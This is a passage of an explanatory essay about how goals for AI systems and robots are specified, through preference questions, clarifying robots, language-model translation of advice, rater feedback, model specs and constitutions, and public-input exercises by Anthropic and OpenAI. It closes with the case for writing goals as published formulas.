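| 30 minutes, $20 | 20 minutes, $40 | $2 | Faster | $2 to $4 |
| 30 minutes, $20 | 20 minutes, $50 | $3 | Slower | $2 to $3 |

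Each answer halves the range, so after eight questions it is less than two cents wide. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of measures. EARS, the method that derives rewards from written descriptions, asks a language model similar questions.

The passenger never has to choose a weight, but the procedure assumes that she answers consistently and that a minute is always worth the same to her. If she chose the slower ride by mistake in the first question, the program would rule out every value above $2. Later answers could not restore those values or contradict the mistake, because the program asks only about the values that remain.

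Shi and Knox also assume that every aim has a measurable proxy. They suggest using peak acceleration to represent collisions, although a car can hit a cyclist without braking hard. If an aim has no proxy, they suggest breaking it into more concrete parts or redefining it. This could clarify a vague wish, but it could also lead people to replace what they want with something easier to measure. Shi and Knox have not yet tested the procedure on users.

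People can also forget to convey something they care about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person guiding a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright in every demonstration, but the arm's distance from a laptop varies. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. The robot looks for quantities that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which one it is unsure about, and asks for more demonstrations.

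In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the neglected quantity. Further demonstrations made the reward slightly worse, by 0.018 without this help and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot's current behaviour. The gain is small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right quantity.

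Asking for more demonstrations means more work for people who already struggled to give them. A follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), had people choose between two simulated movements instead. With 12 participants and ten questions per task, the learned reward improved both when the questions targeted the neglected quantity and when the robot named it. Choosing was also much less physically demanding than guiding the arm. However, one participant did not know how much priority to give the named quantity over the others, and another preferred to balance them all. In simulations, the robot could not learn how to weigh the neglected quantity against the rest from answers about that quantity alone.

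Participants in both studies were teaching the robot four objectives that the researchers had given them. This made success measurable, but the studies do not show how well the methods work when people bring their own aims.

Trabelsi and colleagues have a language model take over more of the translation. A standard algorithm first picks the sites that give the most people access to a health facility within a two-hour walk. The language model then reads the planners' advice and changes how many facilities each district gets, and the algorithm chooses new sites within those limits. The planners set two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β, which guarantee that coverage will be at least this share of the best possible:

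1 − e^(−αβ)

If α and β are both 1, the guarantee is 63%. If α is 0.5 and β is 1, it is 39%. If α is 0, there is no guarantee, and the experiments comparing kinds of feedback for the model used this setting.

Coverage fell as the plans followed the advice more closely. Trabelsi and colleagues defend this because a planner may reasonably favour a district in poor health even if fewer people gain access overall. But in these experiments Google's Gemini model, not Ethiopian planners, wrote all 20 pieces of advice, some of them deliberately contradictory. Gemini also wrote the function that scored how well the plans followed the advice. The experiments show that the system can follow written advice as another model interprets it. It is still unknown whether the planners would recognise their own priorities in the result.

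Zhou and colleagues similarly use a language model to turn answers into a specification. Their program breaks a request for a website into small decisions and asks mostly multiple-choice questions, with "don't know" and "don't care" as possible answers. With GPT-5, the resulting specifications met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation and 48% with no questions. The gains were much smaller with Claude Sonnet 4.5, for which the corresponding figures were 62%, 57% and 60%. Most of the users were simulated by another language model that could consult the full list of requirements, whereas a real customer may not know what they want until they see the website.

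### Who sets the goals of chatbots

The goals of leading language models come partly from raters who compare the models' answers. To train InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. Raters don't need to know mathematics, but they have little control over the goal because the company chooses the questions and writes the instructions.

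Rubrics give more say to whoever writes them, since the writer decides which criteria count and how much. Experts write some rubrics, as doctors did for HealthBench, but language models write others, so part of the goal may have no human author.

Companies also write documents that describe how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against the written principles and gives feedback that people would otherwise have to provide. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as a guide for training and evaluation inside the company and a reference that outsiders can use to criticise it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can debate written principles more easily than the opaque choices of raters.

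A nurse or a lawyer could draft such a document, so mathematics is no longer the main barrier, but the companies still decide what the document says. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) notes that the principles in a constitution, or the judgements used in training, could come from either experts or the affected public. It also warns that a process can be democratic in name only, depending on how it turns people's input into rules.

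### What public input has changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 people to help write a constitution for a language model. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes the participants as demographically representative. They suggested principles and voted on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting constitution. This model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard constitution, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* reports that it performed as well or better overall.

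The exercise had little effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added one principle from it, on disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams across 12 countries, according to *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026). *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) concludes that companies have explored such efforts but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

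OpenAI later used public input to revise the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked four possible answers to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

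The 80% may partly reflect the ranking model's earlier training. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had already learned from data on human preferences, which probably affected how it read the Spec. The model might have agreed with people fairly often whatever the document contained.

OpenAI adopted some of the proposed changes and postponed or rejected others. According to *Positive Alignment*, the company refused to allow custom political content and erotica because of the risks. It had a reasonable argument for caution, because participants had judged individual answers without considering issues like mass political persuasion or children's safety. But the company had also chosen the prompts, and it was less willing to change the Spec's higher-ranking rules.

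A researcher or a language model drafted the proposed changes from the participants' rankings and explanations, and the proposals then went through internal review. OpenAI did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they meant. The exercise therefore let more people contribute, but someone else still translated their aims into proposals.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) argues that collective control should cover a system's objectives and design, not just the data people supply. *Living constitutions* (November 2026) proposes that the public keep revising the constitutions of national AI models. The proposal is meant to start a discussion and leaves open how much power governments and developers would give up.

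### The case for writing goals as formulas

Writing goals in plain language lets more people help set them, but it leaves much of each goal up to the interpreter, which is increasingly a language model. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as inherently underspecified and cites the rule that the model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Different models can interpret this rule differently and rank the same answers in different orders, whereas any program that applies a mathematical reward function to the same measurements will calculate the same score.

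A formula also lets critics work out consequences its designers missed. Knox and colleagues could calculate that a car could crash every 120 metres and still score acceptably under one driving reward, because its numbers were published. They could not have done this for an instruction to drive safely. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias in the health software to its source because, unusually, they knew what it had been trained to predict.

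These advantages depend on people being able to see and understand the formula. The health software had a precise target, but hardly anyone outside the company could examine it. A reward model is also a mathematical function, but it is a neural network with far too many numbers for anyone to read as a statement of goals. Even a short formula can have consequences that aren't obvious until someone calculates them, as with the driving rewards.

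Engineers could make a formula easier to challenge by publishing its trade-offs in ordinary units. In the hospital, the delivery robot loses 1 point for each step and 2 more if the step is in the waiting room. Without discounting, the robot will therefore walk up to two extra steps to avoid one step among the patients. The nurses and patients could argue about whether that is enough, and the engineer could change the waiting-room penalty once they agreed on a better one.
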